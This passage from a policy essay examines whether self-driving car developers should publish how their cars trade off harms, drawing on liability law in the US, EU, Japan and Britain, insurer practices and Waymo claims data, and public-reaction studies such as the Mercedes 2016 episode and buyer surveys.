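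Viscusi thinks GM learned from such verdicts to stop analysing risks. Before it recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch in 2014, the company told staff to avoid the word "defect" and settled claims confidentially. This secrecy may have begun as protection against lawsuits, but the regulator fined GM 35 million dollars, the legal maximum, for failing to report the fault. In 2015 GM agreed to pay 900 million dollars to settle criminal charges that included concealing it.

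There is also an economic argument for punishing concealment more heavily. If a company has only a one in ten chance of being caught, the penalty should be ten times the harm to deter it. Using the US government's 2013 value of $9.1 million per life, Viscusi puts the harm from the 13 deaths first linked to the switch at $118 million, and the right penalty at those odds at $1.18 billion. A company that published its rule before the crash could argue that it deserves no such multiplier. Courts have not adopted the formula, so the company would have to persuade a jury of the general point that concealment deserves more punishment than openness.

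Suppose a jury would award 3 million dollars in punitive damages over a published rule and 10 million over a hidden one. Secrecy would then save the company money on average only if the victim's lawyers had less than a 30% chance of uncovering the hidden rule. In a lawsuit over a death, the chance is probably much higher than 30%. It is lower for minor crashes, which usually settle early, and publication might encourage more of those victims to sue. Jurors may also distinguish between hiding a rule from a regulator and not putting it on a website.

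In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, killed a woman standing beside a parked vehicle. It ordered Tesla to pay about 243 million dollars, including 200 million in punitive damages. The victims' lawyers criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and quoted Elon Musk's public claims about the system. They also accused the company of withholding crash data, which their expert had recovered. The case wasn't about how a car ranks harms, and a human was supposed to be supervising. But the lawyers used both Tesla's public statements and its alleged withholding of data against it, so a company can't protect itself just by saying less.

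### The new EU rules on evidence

Secrecy will also become less useful in European courts. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the EU's new product liability law, covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a country is late, victims there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

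The victim must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. But a victim who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include weights, thresholds and test results. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document.

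The court must presume that the car was defective if any of these conditions holds:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The car broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm.
- The case is so technically complex that proving the defect would be excessively difficult, and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

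The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. But a company that says nobody can explain how its neural network treats cyclists would help the victim meet the last condition.

Publication could hurt a manufacturer under the second condition. If its published rule prioritized passengers over cyclists in emergencies, contrary to the EU's approval rules, an injured cyclist would have evidence of the breach without requesting any documents. That is a reason to change the rule rather than keep it secret, because a court could order the manufacturer to disclose it anyway.

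Under the new directive, information about a risk can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a company could not defend a 60-centimetre passing distance by saying it had told cyclists about it. Cars sold before the deadline generally stay under the old directive, which left each country to set its own procedure for disclosing evidence. For those cars, keeping the rule secret may remain an advantage for years in countries where courts rarely order companies to hand over documents.

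### When an official rule protects a developer

Developers would have less to fear from publishing a rule if an authority had approved it. Viscusi describes a Texas case in which a court overturned punitive damages against Ford because its seat-belt part was consistent with what the federal regulator had found acceptable. The EU directive exempts a manufacturer from liability if the defect results from complying with legal requirements. That defence would seldom cover a passing distance or a risk threshold, because EU and German law leave those numbers to the developer.

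The German commission compared collision avoidance systems with airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but BMVI's report says the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything reasonably expected of it to minimise such risks. The comparison fits a sensor that fails despite careful testing better than it fits a harm-tradeoff rule, because a car that moves closer to a cyclist to avoid a lorry is working as its engineers intended. A closer parallel is the American airbags of the 1990s, which killed some children and small adults when they inflated as designed, while saving many more people.

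Japanese guidelines from March 2026 go further, saying that the people who program, build, sell or operate an automated car should not face criminal punishment if the car is set to protect more lives than it takes. The guidelines come from the International Association of Traffic and Safety Sciences (IATSS), whose project group included lawyers, doctors and Honda engineers. They illustrate the rule with two dilemmas. In clear weather, the car must kill either one person or two. In rain, it must either go straight and kill a pedestrian or turn left and kill its three occupants. In both cases, the car may take the course that kills one person.

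IATSS treats that choice as justified, meaning that it isn't legally wrong, but the German commission considered it unlawful even for a human driver to kill one person to save several. The rain case could also conflict with the commission's protection for people not involved in creating traffic risks. A company that published one rule worldwide might therefore be describing a choice that is lawful in Japan but unlawful in Germany.

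The guidelines also answer part of the confession argument. According to them, a developer who knows in the abstract that a dilemma may end in death does not intend that death, because intent requires a more specific awareness of the unlawful outcome. Published weights prove only abstract knowledge, since nobody knows in advance whom the car will meet.

Negligence is a separate question. Under the Hand formula, named after an American judge, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost, C, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Suppose better detection of fallen cyclists would cost 3 million euros and prevent a loss of 10 million. If the chance of that loss is 50%, P × L is 5 million, and a company that skips the precaution is negligent. If the chance is 10%, P × L is 1 million, and skipping the precaution isn't negligent.

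IATSS also describes the test as making every possible effort with the latest technology. That standard is much stricter, because it would require a company to buy the better detection in both cases. A developer who relied on the formula alone could be held liable if a court applied the stricter wording.

The protection has other limits. The guidelines state that they don't bind courts and that victims must receive compensation even when nobody has committed a crime. They also don't protect a developer who avoids choosing, since they call it highly irresponsible to let a car continue on its course in a dilemma.

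Viscusi proposes a different protection for companies. If a risk analysis follows the government's methods and uses the value the government assigns to a life, the company could present it in its defence, but the victim's lawyers could not introduce it against the company. An analysis that favoured a safety feature the company then rejected would get no protection. Legislators could protect harm-tradeoff rules in a similar way, on condition that the company publishes them. Some victims would lose useful evidence, so the protection should not apply when a car breaks the published rule.

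### When the car breaks the published rule

A company that publishes a rule its cars don't follow also risks a separate kind of claim. In many American states, a seller who publicly misstates an important fact about a product can be liable to a consumer who relied on the statement and was hurt, even if the mistake was honest. Most injured cyclists would struggle to make such a claim, since they would have to show that they had read the rule and ridden differently because of it. A passenger who chose the service for its published safety rules would have a better chance.

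Regulators may not need to prove that anyone relied on a statement. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had marketed its driver-assistance features deceptively by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". A published rule such as "our cars always leave cyclists 1.5 metres" could also be misleading if the cars sometimes leave less.

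That promise would be especially risky for a car with a learned ordering, because retraining could reduce the gap without anyone deciding that it should. A dated measurement would be safer to publish, for instance that a particular software version left at least 1.5 metres in 9,940 of 10,000 test overtakes in May. That statement would remain true after an update in June. A lawyer could still ask about the other 60 overtakes, and the company would need to show what it had done about them.

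## What insurers need and use

A company can insure against lawsuits over its cars, which gives the insurer a financial stake in how the cars trade off harms. Insurers are also an obvious audience for restricted disclosure, because they employ risk experts and already handle their clients' secrets. Yet there seems to be no public example of an insurer asking a developer for its harm-tradeoff rule.

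### What insurers ask for

The London broker Consilium finds cover for companies that run automated vehicles. The questions in Consilium's *Autonomous Vehicle Application Form* are mostly about results and routines. Applicants have to provide:

- a record of how much the fleet has operated, and a forecast for the next year
- every loss since the company started, with details of any claim above $25,000
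- where the vehicles drive, their top speed, and the difficult conditions the company has tested, such as snow or bicycles
- past incidents, and how the company reviews cases in which the system disengaged
- permits, security procedures and the rules for hiring safety drivers

Two of the questions relate more closely to the car's decisions. Consilium asks whether the team that specifies the vehicle's behaviour is separate from the team that builds planning and control, but not what the specification contains. It also asks whether safety drivers get an alert when the system ignores an object it has classified as non-threatening. The form has no question about the threshold for ignoring objects, though that threshold affects everyone's safety.

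Counsel for State Farm, a large insurer, made a similar point to California lawmakers, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Insurance carriers say driverless car data is key to rates* (2017). Underwriters wanted data showing that the technology does what its makers advertise, not information on every aspect of a vehicle. If a company advertised a 1.5-metre gap for cyclists, an insurer with this view would ask for the measured gaps and could ignore the weights that produced them.

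Allchorne (2026), a lawyer who advises insurers on claims, suggests in *What data will insurers need to handle automated vehicle claims?* that insurers avoid requesting data beyond core data sets if possible.

This evidence is thin, and the insurer of a large robotaxi fleet may see much more in private. But insurers have good reason not to ask for the rules, since they can often set a price without them.

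### Pricing from claims

The best example is a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which covers 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The human comparison data include more than 500,000 claims over more than 200 billion miles (Waymo, 2024). The study also compared Waymo's cars with the latest human-driven cars, which have driver-assistance systems. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives the number of claims and the results of both comparisons.

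| | Waymo's claims | Compared with all human-driven cars | Compared with the latest human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 88% fewer | 86% fewer |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 92% fewer | 90% fewer |

The percentages imply that average human drivers would have caused about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Two injury claims are a small sample, but if the fleet's true average for that distance were seven, it would have had only a 3% chance of getting two or fewer. Even seven is less than a third of the human figure. An insurer can therefore be fairly confident that this fleet is cheaper to cover than human drivers, without knowing any of the weights in its planner.

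An earlier study by the two companies covered 3.8 million miles. Waymo had no injury claims and 0.78 property claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, object that the human figure relies on estimated mileage, which may be inaccurate. The criticism is fair, but only a very large error would explain a difference this large.

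Waymo and Swiss Re don't seem to have published a newer edition. Jang provides a partial update, counting 648 Waymo crashes in federal reports between June 2025 and April 2026. Waymo's published milestones suggest that its cars drove about 116 million miles in that time, so the rate was about 5.6 crashes per million miles. This doesn't mean that the cars got worse, because the federal reports include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault, whereas the claims study used liability claims as a proxy for at-fault collisions.

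That choice also limits what we can learn about harm tradeoffs from the claims study. In nuTonomy's rulebook experiment, a car programmed to put avoiding blame first accepted a faster crash. A fleet with the same priority could have few liability claims and still injure more people. There is no evidence that Waymo's cars do this, but a claims study would be a poor way to find out. Two injury claims are also far too few to show whether cyclists bear more of the remaining risk than people in cars.

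### New cities, updates and rare crashes

Actuaries have a standard way of handling thin data, called credibility weighting. They mix a group's own record with the average for all groups:

estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Z is between 0 and 1 and rises as the group builds up experience. Waymo's cars in Austin had 10.15 crashes per million miles, but over only about 7 million miles, and Jang calculates a Z of 0.115 for them. The estimate for Austin is therefore about 6.1, with 11.5% of the weight on its own rate and the rest on the four-city average of 5.59. Even Phoenix, with 47 million miles, has a Z of only 0.455.

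A city new to self-driving cars has no crash record for them, so Jang uses data from similar cities, matched on features such as road layout and the number of people who walk to work. For Boston, which most resembles San Francisco, Jang estimates 1.2 crashes per million miles, with a 95% range from 0.14 to 8.3. An insurer could hardly set a precise price when the top of the range is nearly 60 times the bottom.

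The central figure also looks too low, since the lowest rate among the four cities, in Phoenix, was 2.9. Jang's formula for a new city leaves out the software version. Adding the estimated effect of the version involved in about 99% of the crashes would multiply Boston's figure by about six.

Updates are also a problem in cities where the cars already drive. A human driver's habits change slowly, but a new release can change overnight how every car in the fleet drives. S&P Global (2025) lists frequent over-the-air updates among the risks that challenge traditional underwriting. Jang could distinguish only three versions in the public crash reports, so an outsider has little chance of measuring the effect of a single update.

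Rare, severe crashes are the hardest to price. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) acknowledges that 6.1 million miles were not enough to draw meaningful conclusions about how often Waymo's cars would have the most serious collisions. If human drivers cause one death every 100 million miles, a fleet three times as dangerous would still have a 47% chance of driving 25.3 million miles without killing anyone.

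In all these cases the insurer would benefit from knowing more about how the car decides. Test results would be more useful than a list of the weights the car gives to different harms. If an update reduced the gap a car usually leaves for cyclists from 1.5 metres to 1.1, an insurer that saw the test results could raise the premium or object before the first claim arrived.

### Cheap crashes and acceptable crashes

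An insurer who did learn the rule might want the developer to change it for the wrong reasons. In the earlier example of the fallen cyclist, braking carries a 2% risk of a serious injury, while swerving carries a 0.1% risk and does 20,000 euros of damage. Suppose a serious injury costs the insurer 500,000 euros. The expected payouts are:

- Braking: 0.02 × 500,000 = 10,000 euros
- Swerving: 20,000 + 0.001 × 500,000 = 20,500 euros

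Braking saves the insurer 10,500 euros on average, but a car that strictly ranks people above property will swerve. If courts awarded 2 million euros for the same injury, swerving would cost the insurer less. The cheapest action can therefore differ between countries even when the danger to the cyclist is the same.

Payouts also depend on who the victim is. Compensation for lost income is usually higher for a young surgeon than for a pensioner, and a person who needs lifelong care can cost an insurer more than a person who dies. A planner that minimised payouts would steer towards the pensioner and might cause a fatal collision to avoid a disabling one. German and EU law forbid a car to weight lives by personal characteristics, but compensation has to reflect them because it is meant to make up for what a particular person lost.

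The insurer's interests sometimes match the cyclist's. The invented fleet hits either ten cyclists and five oncoming vehicles a year or five cyclists and ten oncoming vehicles. If a collision with a cyclist costs 400,000 euros on average and one with a vehicle costs 150,000, the first pattern costs 4.75 million euros a year and the second 3.5 million. The insurer would therefore want the cars to give cyclists more room. A regulator could welcome that pressure, but should not treat a low premium as proof that a car divides risk fairly.

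### Britain's insurer-pays-first scheme

Insurers have the strongest interest in a car's decisions when they can recover their money from its manufacturer. Under Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, a cyclist knocked down by an insured car that was driving itself can claim from the car's insurer. The insurer must pay if the car caused or partly caused the accident, but pays less if the cyclist was partly responsible. The cyclist doesn't have to prove that the car was defective or that anyone was careless. Once a court or an agreement has fixed the amount, the insurer can claim from anyone else who was liable to the cyclist, such as the manufacturer.

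Morgan, in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, argues that this turns insurers into indirect regulators. They can charge more for dangerous models and, unlike most cyclists, can afford the experts needed to sue a technology company. But the Act gives them no new grounds for suing, so they face the usual difficulties of a product liability claim.

Why the car moved as it did could decide such a claim. The insurer has a much better case if the car passed the cyclist at 60 centimetres to save its passenger a few seconds than if it did so because a lorry had drifted across the line and left no other room. To tell which happened, the insurer needs the car's records and some idea of how the planner weighed delay against risk.

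Insurers have no guarantee of getting usable data after a crash. Insurance Times (2026) covered the problem in spring 2026, when Waymo had just begun autonomous driving in London with a human at the wheel. Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, the insurers' vehicle research centre, thought claims handling wouldn't work as things stood, because nobody had to give insurers the data. An operator might no longer have the record by the time an insurer asked for it, or might keep it in a format that only its own engineers understood. Polly Sayers, a legal adviser at HCR Law, warned that manufacturers could refuse to share data on the grounds of trade secrets.

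Morgan thinks this problem may be overstated, because insurers can refuse to cover models whose makers won't cooperate. That threat is weaker against a manufacturer with its own insurance company, which Morgan gives as one reason manufacturers may not want to share data with other insurers.

Sometimes there may be no record to share. In 2022 S&P Global reported that cars with automated lane keeping had to store data only for a "detectable collision", which typically meant one that set off an airbag. Matthew Avery of Thatcham estimated that these make up about one crash in ten. Weightmans' *Data sharing principles for AVs* criticises airbag deployment as too high a threshold, partly because it excludes near misses. The threshold is especially bad for cyclists, because a car can badly injure one without setting off its airbags.

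The government may change this. In a consultation that ran until 5 March 2026, it promised to consider making manufacturers share data with insurers "where necessary", as quoted in Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research supports automated vehicles consultation*. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* says the possible uses include pricing, risk modelling and incident analysis. Access for pricing would matter more for harm tradeoffs than access for incident analysis, because insurers could examine a fleet's near misses without waiting for an injury.

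A published rule could also make it harder for victims to get compensation. The Act covers an "accident", and Morgan finds it unclear whether that includes a car deliberately hitting one person to spare others. If the developer had announced that its cars would do this, an insurer could quote the announcement and argue that the collision was not an accident. Morgan thinks the courts might still make the insurer pay if they interpret "accident" as they do for ordinary cars. Parliament could remove the doubt by stating that the Act covers such collisions.

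The scheme can also leave the insurer's costs below the harm done. Morgan reports that the insurer's liability for property damage stops at £1.2 million per accident, while the Act sets no such limit for injuries. Under the Act, if an accident burns down a £20 million warehouse, the insurer owes no more for the building than it would for a £1.2 million one.

### Rate filings as a precedent

American insurers already disclose decision rules of their own. In most states, a car insurer must file its rates with the state's insurance department, along with the rules for calculating them. A typical formula multiplies a base price by a factor for each characteristic, and the filing contains these numbers as well as the principles. For example, a hypothetical driver with a base price of $800, a factor of 1.3 for a recent crash and a factor of 0.9 for low mileage would pay $936.

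California's Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, also partly fixes how car insurers rank the factors that set premiums. A driver's safety record must matter most, followed by annual mileage and then years of driving experience. Insurers choose the weights within that ranking and need approval before using them. A legislature could likewise rank the priorities in harm-tradeoff rules and require developers to file their weights.

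Insurers and regulators have fought over how much of this material the public may see. State Farm argued that data on its business in each California ZIP code were a trade secret, but in 2004 the state's Supreme Court ruled that Proposition 103 made them public. Many other states require insurers or modeling firms to file the models behind the credit-based scores that insurers use to predict claims, but regulators keep those models confidential.

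A dispute in Maryland shows what each approach can achieve. In 2013 Allstate filed a plan for adjusting its customers' prices, and the regulator rejected it as unfairly discriminatory without needing the public's help. Journalists at The Markup and Consumer Reports later analysed the filing and found that the plan would have given the largest increases to customers already paying the most. That gave customers in other states a reason to ask whether Allstate was using something similar there.

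The precedent is weaker for predicting behaviour. Anyone with the pricing formula and a customer's details can calculate the premium, but nobody can work out a car's path from its weights alone, so a filing for harm-tradeoff rules would also need test results.

Existing rate filings won't fill the gap, because they contain the insurer's rules for setting prices, not the car's rules for dividing risk. Jang points out that a regulator could use the new model to find out which cities' crashes a proposed rate relies on. A rate for Boston would rely mainly on crashes in San Francisco. The regulator would still have to learn from the developer how much room the cars would leave cyclists in Boston.

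## Would publication provoke a public backlash?

An insurer who reads that a car gives cyclists and passengers equal weight will put the figure in a spreadsheet. A newspaper may turn it into a headline about whom the car will kill. Some people therefore fear that openness about harm-tradeoff rules would cost lives. Their objection has four premises:

1. Any explicit ranking of harms offends many people.
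2. Offended people refuse to use the cars, or press politicians to restrict them.
3. Slower adoption costs lives, because self-driving cars are safer than human drivers.
4. It costs more lives than publication would save.

In *The Moral Psychology of AI*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan call the refusal in the second premise the "ethical opt-out". People outside the cars can't opt out, so if they are angry, they are more likely to put pressure on a company through a city council.

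### The Mercedes-Benz interview

At the Paris motor show in October 2016, the journalist Michael Taylor asked Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, whom the company's self-driving cars would save. "Save the one in the car," von Hugo replied, according to *Save the driver, says Benz* (Taylor, 2016). He reasoned that a car protecting its own passengers is fairly certain to save them, but if it sacrifices them, nobody knows what will happen to the people it was meant to spare.

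This argument is about certainty and doesn't require valuing passengers more than pedestrians. Suppose swerving into a wall has an 80% chance of killing the passenger and a 30% chance of killing a pedestrian, while braking has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian and leaves the passenger safe. Swerving causes 1.1 expected deaths and braking 0.9, so a planner that weighted both lives equally would brake. With ten pedestrians, each facing the same risks, swerving causes 3.8 expected deaths and braking 9, so the same planner would swerve.

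Taylor's article went further than the remarks it quoted. It said Mercedes had settled the choice between its passengers and a pedestrian, "or 10 pedestrians", though von Hugo mentions no such number in the quotations. *Car and Driver* published its own version on 7 October. New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) then reported that Mercedes would program its cars to put occupants first. The headline of Brown's article, *Mercedes's Self-Driving Cars Will Kill Pedestrians Over Drivers*, left out the reasoning.

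Less than two weeks after the *Car and Driver* report, Mercedes and its parent company, Daimler, withdrew the claim. In a statement printed in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, Daimler denied having decided in favour of occupants and said that neither programmers nor machines were entitled to weigh the value of human lives. It added that German law forbids choosing one person over another, and promised the highest possible safety for all road users. Mercedes also told Jalopnik that *Car and Driver* had misquoted von Hugo and left out some words, but Daimler's statement doesn't identify them. The magazine had heard nothing about an error when Jalopnik contacted it.

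The episode partly supports the objection. A company gave a fairly clear ordering, then after bad publicity retreated to a principle that nobody could use to predict what its cars would do. The correction didn't fully work either. *All things equal*, a 2025 study of how experts on automated vehicles judge trolley problems, still reports that Mercedes announced it would put occupants first.

The Mercedes episode is weaker evidence that *any* ranking would cause offence, because people were reacting to a particular one. Jalopnik argued that a carmaker can't win, because saving the passengers sounds monstrous, especially from a luxury brand with rich customers, and nobody will buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers. But a company can also give everyone equal weight, and EU law now pushes companies towards doing so by forbidding them to put passengers above people outside the car. Mercedes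 also had no driverless car on sale in 2016, so we can't tell from the episode whether offended customers would have stayed away.

### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

The main evidence for the second premise is six online surveys that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran in 2015 with 1,928 people in the United States. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints their paper, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, with notes.

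In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The number of lives mattered a great deal, since only 23% of people in the second survey approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

People were less keen to own such a car. The third survey asked 259 people how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. When they imagined riding with a family member, the median answer was 19 for a car that would minimise casualties and 50 for one that would protect its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points between algorithms. The algorithm that would kill the car's own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a choice for other people's cars, but only 33 as a choice for a car they would buy themselves.

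The last survey asked 393 people about a law requiring cars to minimise casualties. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without the law and 21 with it. The researchers concluded that such a law might delay self-driving cars so much that more people would die from the delay than the rule would save.

The survey that found this fall from 59 to 21 compared a regulated car with an unregulated one, not a published rule with a secret one. People offered an unregulated car could assume it would protect them. A company whose cars treated passengers and pedestrians equally might lose some customers by announcing it, but these surveys don't measure how many. They also describe passengers facing certain death, whereas the rule a car follows in most overtakes changes a passenger's risk by a few chances in ten million. The researchers warned that they had measured opinion at the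 very start of a new public issue, and that it might change.

### Which rankings cause outrage

A rule that is popular in one country may be disliked in another. In the Moral Machine, an online game whose results appeared in 2018, players chose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions, according to Scimex. Players generally preferred to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied by culture. Sophos reports that players from individualistic cultures cared more about sparing the larger group, while players from collectivistic cultures put less emphasis on sparing the young.

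The game forced players to pick a victim, which can make people seem more eager to rank lives than they are. A later study, *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022), found that about 40% chose to treat the groups equally when they had that option.

In 2021, Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found that people were angrier at a car that deliberately selected its victim by group than at one that killed without regard to group. People were also angrier at a car that deliberately killed an elderly person instead of a child than at one that killed a child indiscriminately, even though most people would rather save the child. So a company that polled the public and adopted the winning ranking could end up with the rule that causes the most anger.

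This counts against the first premise. "We give every person equal weight" is an explicit rule, and it avoids the kind of discrimination that outraged people most. A company that obeys German and EU law has no ranking by personal characteristics to publish anyway.

Takaguchi and colleagues come closest to testing what happens when buyers learn the rule. They surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan. Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to buy a driverless car, without hearing how it would behave in a crash. Later they rated this again, assuming that every driverless car followed one stated rule.

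| Rule | Average rating, UK | Average rating, Japan |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 5.13 | 5.66 |
| Save the most people | 4.14 | 4.17 |
| Save the occupants | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| Save the pedestrians | 3.58 | 4.77 |

Every stated rule made people less willing to buy a self-driving car. In the UK, the share likely to buy one fell from 74% to 47% if all cars saved their occupants. In Japan, it fell from 82% to 60% if all cars saved pedestrians.

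However, 77% of the British participants and 79% of the Japanese would have bought a car under at least one of the three rules. Those shares are close to the original 74% and 82%, so stating a rule seems to have put off few people. Sales would fall because people disagree about which rule is right, and a company that publishes one will disappoint those who wanted another.

The study can't separate the effect of disclosing a rule from the effect of making it compulsory, because participants learned the rule at the same time as they learned that it applied to every car. It also had no comparison group that answered the purchase question twice without hearing a rule, so some of the drop may come from spending ten minutes thinking about fatal crashes. And the rules were absolute, such as always saving the pedestrians, which is much more dramatic than the passing distances a company might publish.

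The answers also depended on whom people imagined. In the UK, 23% preferred to buy a car that saved its occupants, but 57% did when they imagined a young relative who often rode in it. When they imagined the relative as a frequent pedestrian, the share who wanted the car to save pedestrians rose from 23% to 50%. Public reaction to a published rule will probably also depend on whether the first news story shows a family in the car or a child on a crossing.

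Takaguchi and colleagues suggest letting buyers choose their own setting, since this seems to lead to the most sales. Buyers could then put cyclists at greater risk without the cyclists having a say. The EU's approval rules also leave little room for buyer-chosen settings.

### The missing experiment

Most of these studies measure which rule people prefer, not whether telling people the rule makes them trust the car less. To test that, researchers would have to tell one group a car's actual rule, tell another group nothing, and compare how many people in each group then took a ride. No such experiment seems to have been published.

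Recent work on transparency concerns information other than how a car ranks harms. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) randomly assigned licensed drivers to receive more or less information in two driving scenarios, then asked how much they trusted the car. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), nearly all of the 41 participants said that lack of trust made them reluctant to adopt self-driving cars. Many thought it would help to know how the car would behave in specific situations and why. It may help, but some people may dislike the reasons they are given.

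A robotaxi company could run the missing experiment cheaply by showing randomly chosen users of its app either no statement, a general principle or a set of measured passing distances, then counting how many in each group booked a ride in the following month. It could also test different ways of presenting the same rule. *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* (Furey and Hill, 2020) argues that publicising trolley cases may put people off because it draws attention to very rare events. If so, a company would do better to publish how much room its cars leave cyclists than how they would choose between victims in a trolley case.

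Polls show that many people already distrust self-driving cars, although companies publish very little about how they rank harms. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that their greatest fear was job losses. Publishing a harm-tradeoff rule would not affect that fear. In a survey of 1,280 people in Los Angeles County, only 5% had recently used a driverless taxi and most doubted that the cars were safe (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). A poll described in *Texans support autonomous vehicles, but want stronger safety standards* (Ardary, 2026) found that Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from companies. A company that published its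 test results could at least cite them in response to those demands.

### A cat, a duck and a frank executive

On 27 October 2025 a Waymo robotaxi ran over KitKat, a cat who lived in a shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away after picking up passengers. It promised a donation to an animal charity but did not reply to a request to review the video (Mission Local, 2025). Neighbours built a shrine. Some put up signs attacking Waymo, and others put up signs about people killed by human drivers (Ha, 2025, *Beloved SF cat's death fuels Waymo criticism*).

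Jackie Fielder, who represents the district on the city's Board of Supervisors, called for local votes on whether driverless cars may operate. Fielder objected that corporations were making choices that affected neighbourhoods "without our consent" (Nguyen, 2025, *Safety and labor concerns arise following Waymo killing of neighborhood cat*).

The anger arose even though no company had published a ranking of cats and people, so a single death can cause a backlash without any disclosure. Fielder complained partly about not being asked, and secrecy would strengthen that complaint. Still, a published rule could have added to the anger. If Waymo's website had listed a numerical penalty for hitting a small animal, that number would probably have appeared on the signs.

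In the spring of 2026, a self-driving car run by Avride killed a duck near her nest in Austin. *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026) reports a resident's complaint that the car neither slowed nor hesitated. The car may have failed to detect the duck, or it may have detected her and given more weight to the danger of braking suddenly. Residents had no way to tell which, and a published rule for small animals would have helped them only in combination with the car's records.

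The best recent evidence that frankness offends people is the reaction to remarks by Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive. In an interview in San Francisco the same week as KitKat's death, a journalist asked her whether society would accept a death potentially caused by a robot. The Independent reports that she replied, "I think that society will." She also said that Waymo talks about when such days will come, not whether, and plans for them. Daily Dot described a renewed backlash from people who found the remarks callous.

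Mawakana conceded only that the risk isn't zero, which is true of every vehicle, and said nothing about how the cars divide risk. The remark still caused offence, which is a reason to doubt that the public would welcome a table of weights. Mawakana also said that companies should be transparent and that society should hold them to a high standard of safety, but those comments were less likely to be quoted.

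Online anger is a poor measure of how many people will stop using a service, and both controversies seem to have had little practical effect. California let Waymo expand onto freeways in San Francisco and Los Angeles two weeks after KitKat died, according to a column on democracy.community. A year later, Broderick (2026) reported in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* that Americans might be warming to self-driving cars.

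### How much delay would outweigh the benefits

The third premise is plausible for at least one fleet. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) cites an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. That figure covers crashes, not deaths, but if deaths fell by even roughly as much, a long delay would cause many deaths.

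The fourth premise depends on how large the backlash is. Imagine a country where human drivers would kill 1,000 people a year if they did all the driving, and self-driving cars would kill 300. The self-driving cars do 30% of the driving, so the yearly toll is

0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 300 = 790

Now suppose companies publish their rules, critics find mistakes, and the corrections make the self-driving cars 10% safer. If people keep using them as much as before, annual deaths fall to 781. But if some people go back to driving themselves, the gain disappears once the self-driving share drops from 30% to about 28.8%. If the share drops to 25%, about 28 more people die each year than if the companies had published nothing.

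So the objection holds only if the backlash lasts, though the backlash need not be huge. If the share fell to 25% for one year and then recovered, by the fifth year publication would have prevented more deaths than it caused.

The calculation assumes that everyone who avoids a robotaxi drives instead, but someone who takes the train may be safer than they would be in a robotaxi. It also assumes that demand from riders limits how fast the fleet grows. A company with more customers than cars can lose some customers without its fleet driving fewer miles. The total number of deaths also doesn't show who dies. If the fleet saves lives overall by making passengers much safer and cyclists slightly less safe, secrecy keeps passengers riding while exposing cyclists to more risk.

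### When people are right to be angry

Some of the people offended by a published rule will have good moral grounds for their anger. The philosopher David Luban would count that against the rule itself, whereas those who fear a backlash count all the offence against publication. The people angered by the reported Mercedes policy objected to a priority that EU law now prohibits.

Other anger is less reasonable, because people may hold cars to a standard they wouldn't apply to a person. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* found that people judge the same action in a dilemma differently when a car takes it than when a human does, and suggests that addressing this openly could help self-driving cars succeed. Tsipursky thinks that a plain-language "safety contract" explaining how robotaxis behave around cyclists, emergency crews and blocked lanes would strengthen the case for them. Neither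 source tested whether openness helps in these ways.

Companies also have to consider how people would react if a secret rule came out. Cruise probably hurt its chances of keeping its California permits by not telling regulators the worst part of its 2023 crash, although it might have lost them over the crash alone.

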